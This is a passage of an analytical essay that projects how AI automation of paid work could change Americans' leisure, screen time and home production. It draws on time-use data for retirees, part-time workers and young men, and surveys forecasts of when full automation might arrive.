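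The top of this range would raise leisure by only 2 percent. Leisure could also fall, since one American diary study found that people in jobs exposed to ChatGPT worked longer after its release.

### If half of paid hours disappear

Half of 21.2 hours a week per person is 10.6 hours. If employers shared the cut equally among workers, the average worker would go from 35 hours a week to about 17.5, close to the fifteen-hour week that Keynes forecast. The average American working week fell by almost 16 hours between 1900 and 2005, so the cut in this case would be slightly larger than that one and would happen over however long AI takes.

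The closest historical group is workers who got a shorter week at the same pay. If people spent four fifths of the freed time on leisure, as assumed for Japan and South Korea, they would gain 8.5 hours of leisure, including about 6.5 hours of screen time, and their home production would not increase.

However, employees in the four-day-week trials worked only about five fewer hours, and many first used the extra day to catch up on chores. Part-time workers are a better match for the size of the cut. They averaged 18 hours of work a week in 2025, about 21 fewer than full-time workers, but had only six more hours of leisure. If people divided 10.6 freed hours the same way, they would gain about three hours of leisure, two of them on screens. The recession pattern gives about the same amount of leisure, plus four hours of home production.

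Three hours is probably too low. Many part-time workers chose short hours to make time for classes or children, and someone whose employer halves their job may have neither. Adults who don't live with children are a closer match for people without such commitments, and their pattern implies between five and six hours, near the middle of the range.

An average also doesn't show how the free time is distributed. If AI halved paid hours by eliminating half of all jobs, half of today's workers would gain 35 hours a week and the other half would gain none. Those who lost their jobs would also lose their colleagues and routine, even if their incomes were protected.

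### If nearly all paid hours disappear

Suppose 5 percent of paid work survives, because people want a human priest or footballer, or because the law requires a human judge. The other 95 percent is about 20 hours a week per person.

Retirees are the closest comparison, since most have stopped working and still have an income. In 2025, Americans aged 65 to 74 spent 2.7 fewer hours a day on work and related activities than people ten years younger, and had 1.7 more hours of leisure. If people divided 20 freed hours a week the same way, about 13 would go to leisure, 10 of them on screens, and five to home production. The average American would then have 49 hours of leisure a week, as much as people aged 65 to 74 have now.

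Retirees' extra leisure was mostly passive, but for each hour not worked, people aged 65 to 74 also spent about six minutes more reading, four minutes more on religious, civic and voluntary activities, and two minutes more on sport and exercise. They spent two or three minutes less socialising than people aged 55 to 64, despite having far more time for it.

The low end of the range comes from adults living with children. Those without jobs put half of each hour freed from paid work into chores, shopping and care. If everyone did the same, people would gain only about five hours of leisure and do ten more hours of home production. That could happen if parents kept raising their standards, as American parents did from the 1990s onwards, but many households have no children to spend the time on.

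The table brings together the three projections, in hours a week for each person aged 15 and over.

| Paid hours that AI removes | Hours freed | Closest group | Added leisure | Added screen time | Added home production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 0.8 | workers who use AI now | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Half | 10.6 | workers given shorter weeks at the same pay | 3 to 8.5 | 2 to 6.5 | 0 to 4 |
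| Nearly all | 20 | retirees | 5 to 13 | 3 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

These ranges show how much the historical groups differ from one another. They are not margins of error, and the true figure could fall outside them, especially in the bottom row.

The last column is the most doubtful, because a machine that can do nearly all paid work can probably cook and clean too. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). A robot no faster than a person still frees that person's time if nobody has to supervise it.

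Americans spent 13.9 hours a week on household activities such as cooking, cleaning and gardening in 2025. If machines did half of that, home production would fall by seven hours instead of rising. People would then have 27 freed hours, and leisure might absorb nearly all of them, twice the top of the range in the table.

### Why the estimates for young men don't stretch

Aguiar and colleagues estimated that when young men's leisure rises by 1 percent, their computer time rises by about 2.5 percent. For several reasons, such estimates are easy to misuse when projecting screen time directly from them.

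Aguiar and colleagues define leisure more broadly than the Bureau does, counting any time spent sleeping, eating and washing beyond a combined seven hours a day. By their measure, men aged 21 to 30 had 63 hours of leisure a week in 2014–17. By the Bureau's, men aged 25 to 34 had 35 hours in 2025. Six extra hours is about 9.5 percent of the larger total and 17 percent of the smaller one. The estimate of 2.5 applies to the percentage increase in the broader measure, so it implies a rise of less than 25 percent in computer time. Using the Bureau's total by mistake would give a rise of more than 40 percent.

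The responses are also meant for small changes. If young men lost nearly all their paid work and their leisure rose by half, from 63 hours to 95, that would equal about 41 successive increases of 1 percent. With the same response to each increase, they would spend 17 hours on computers, 26 on television, 35 on sleep, meals and washing, 9 on socialising and 12 on other leisure. That adds up to 99 hours, four more than they would have. The responses can't stay constant, because as computers take up more of a person's leisure, the average pastime becomes more like computer use.

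Young men are also unusual, since the same method gives a response of about 1.4 for men and women aged 31 to 55 and about 1.8 for women in their twenties. The model also assumes that having more money doesn't change how people divide a given amount of leisure. That is reasonable for small differences in income, but much less so if AI made people rich enough to travel whenever they liked.

The projection above therefore uses these estimates only for the share of added leisure that goes to screens, which is similar in the figures for older people.

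### Why confidence falls as automation rises

The projection for a 4 percent saving is the most reliable. It draws on people who already use AI, and it can't be far wrong, since it concerns only 51 minutes. It may go out of date quickly, though, because the heaviest users already report saving far more.

No country has halved its paid hours within a few years without cutting pay. Part-time workers live among full-time workers and often chose their hours. If everyone's hours fell together, people would have more others to spend time with and might socialise more than part-time workers do now. Companies would also have an incentive to sell them new ways to fill the time.

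No modern society has lived without paid work. Hunter-gatherers had no wages, but they still had to find their own food. Retirees spent decades in jobs, which gave them skills, habits, friends and often a sense of having earned their rest. A 20-year-old who will never need a job would not have gained these from work. Young people also study partly to prepare for work. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 24 hours a week on education in 2025, and the projection assumes this would continue. If many of them stopped, the age group that already spends the most time on games and computers would have more free time, and they would lose practice at difficult things when they most needed it.

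How people spend their leisure also changes. In 2004–07, young American men without jobs had nearly 30 hours more leisure a week than those with jobs and spent 5.4 hours a week on computers and games. Ten years later, young men without jobs spent 12 hours, more than they spent socialising or on reading, exercise and hobbies. A careful projection in 2007 would have been too low by more than half because games and social media improved. AI could change entertainment faster than that, for example by producing a film or a companion to suit each viewer. In an economy with jobs, better entertainment also gives people a reason to work less. Once the jobs have gone, it can only change how people spend their time, so the screen-time figures for full automation are more likely to be too low than too high.

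Norms could have the opposite effect. American families did more laundry once they had washing machines, and parents later took on far more childcare without a new machine causing the change. People with 20 extra hours might decide that children need constant tuition, or that a decent meal takes three hours to cook. The 2025 diaries give no basis for predicting which standards would rise.

### How soon the larger changes could arrive

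Forecasts of when AI could do nearly all work differ by a decade or more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much sooner than he used to predict. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected full automation of remote work alone to take about 30 years.

Erdil thinks there is around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI improves itself until it is better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, thinks it is more likely than not. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. If it can, each improvement would speed up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect that.

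Patel, who hosted the debate, recently moved towards the shorter forecast. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has become so good at, in that a machine can try thousands of ideas and check whether each one works. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

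Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do but doesn't give a date for the end of paid work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already do all office work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it will matter most. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, paid hours could fall slowly for decades after AI matched human experts, because companies would have to redesign jobs,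 regulators allow the changes and customers accept them.

The history of time use mostly supports the view that automation changes daily life slowly. Washing machines were common in American homes decades before women's housework fell much, and Danish workers' hours hadn't changed two years after ChatGPT appeared. But people had to reorganise their lives around earlier machines, whereas AI agents can do some of the reorganising themselves. One software company came close to doubling its output within a year of deciding to. Physical work may take longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a stricter test: whether AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen.

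The projection depends on when full automation arrives, because the date determines who would live through it. If nearly all paid hours disappeared by 2030, most adults would already have worked, and retirees would be a fair guide to them. If that took until the 2060s, many adults would have grown up expecting little or no paid work, and the record contains almost no evidence about such people.
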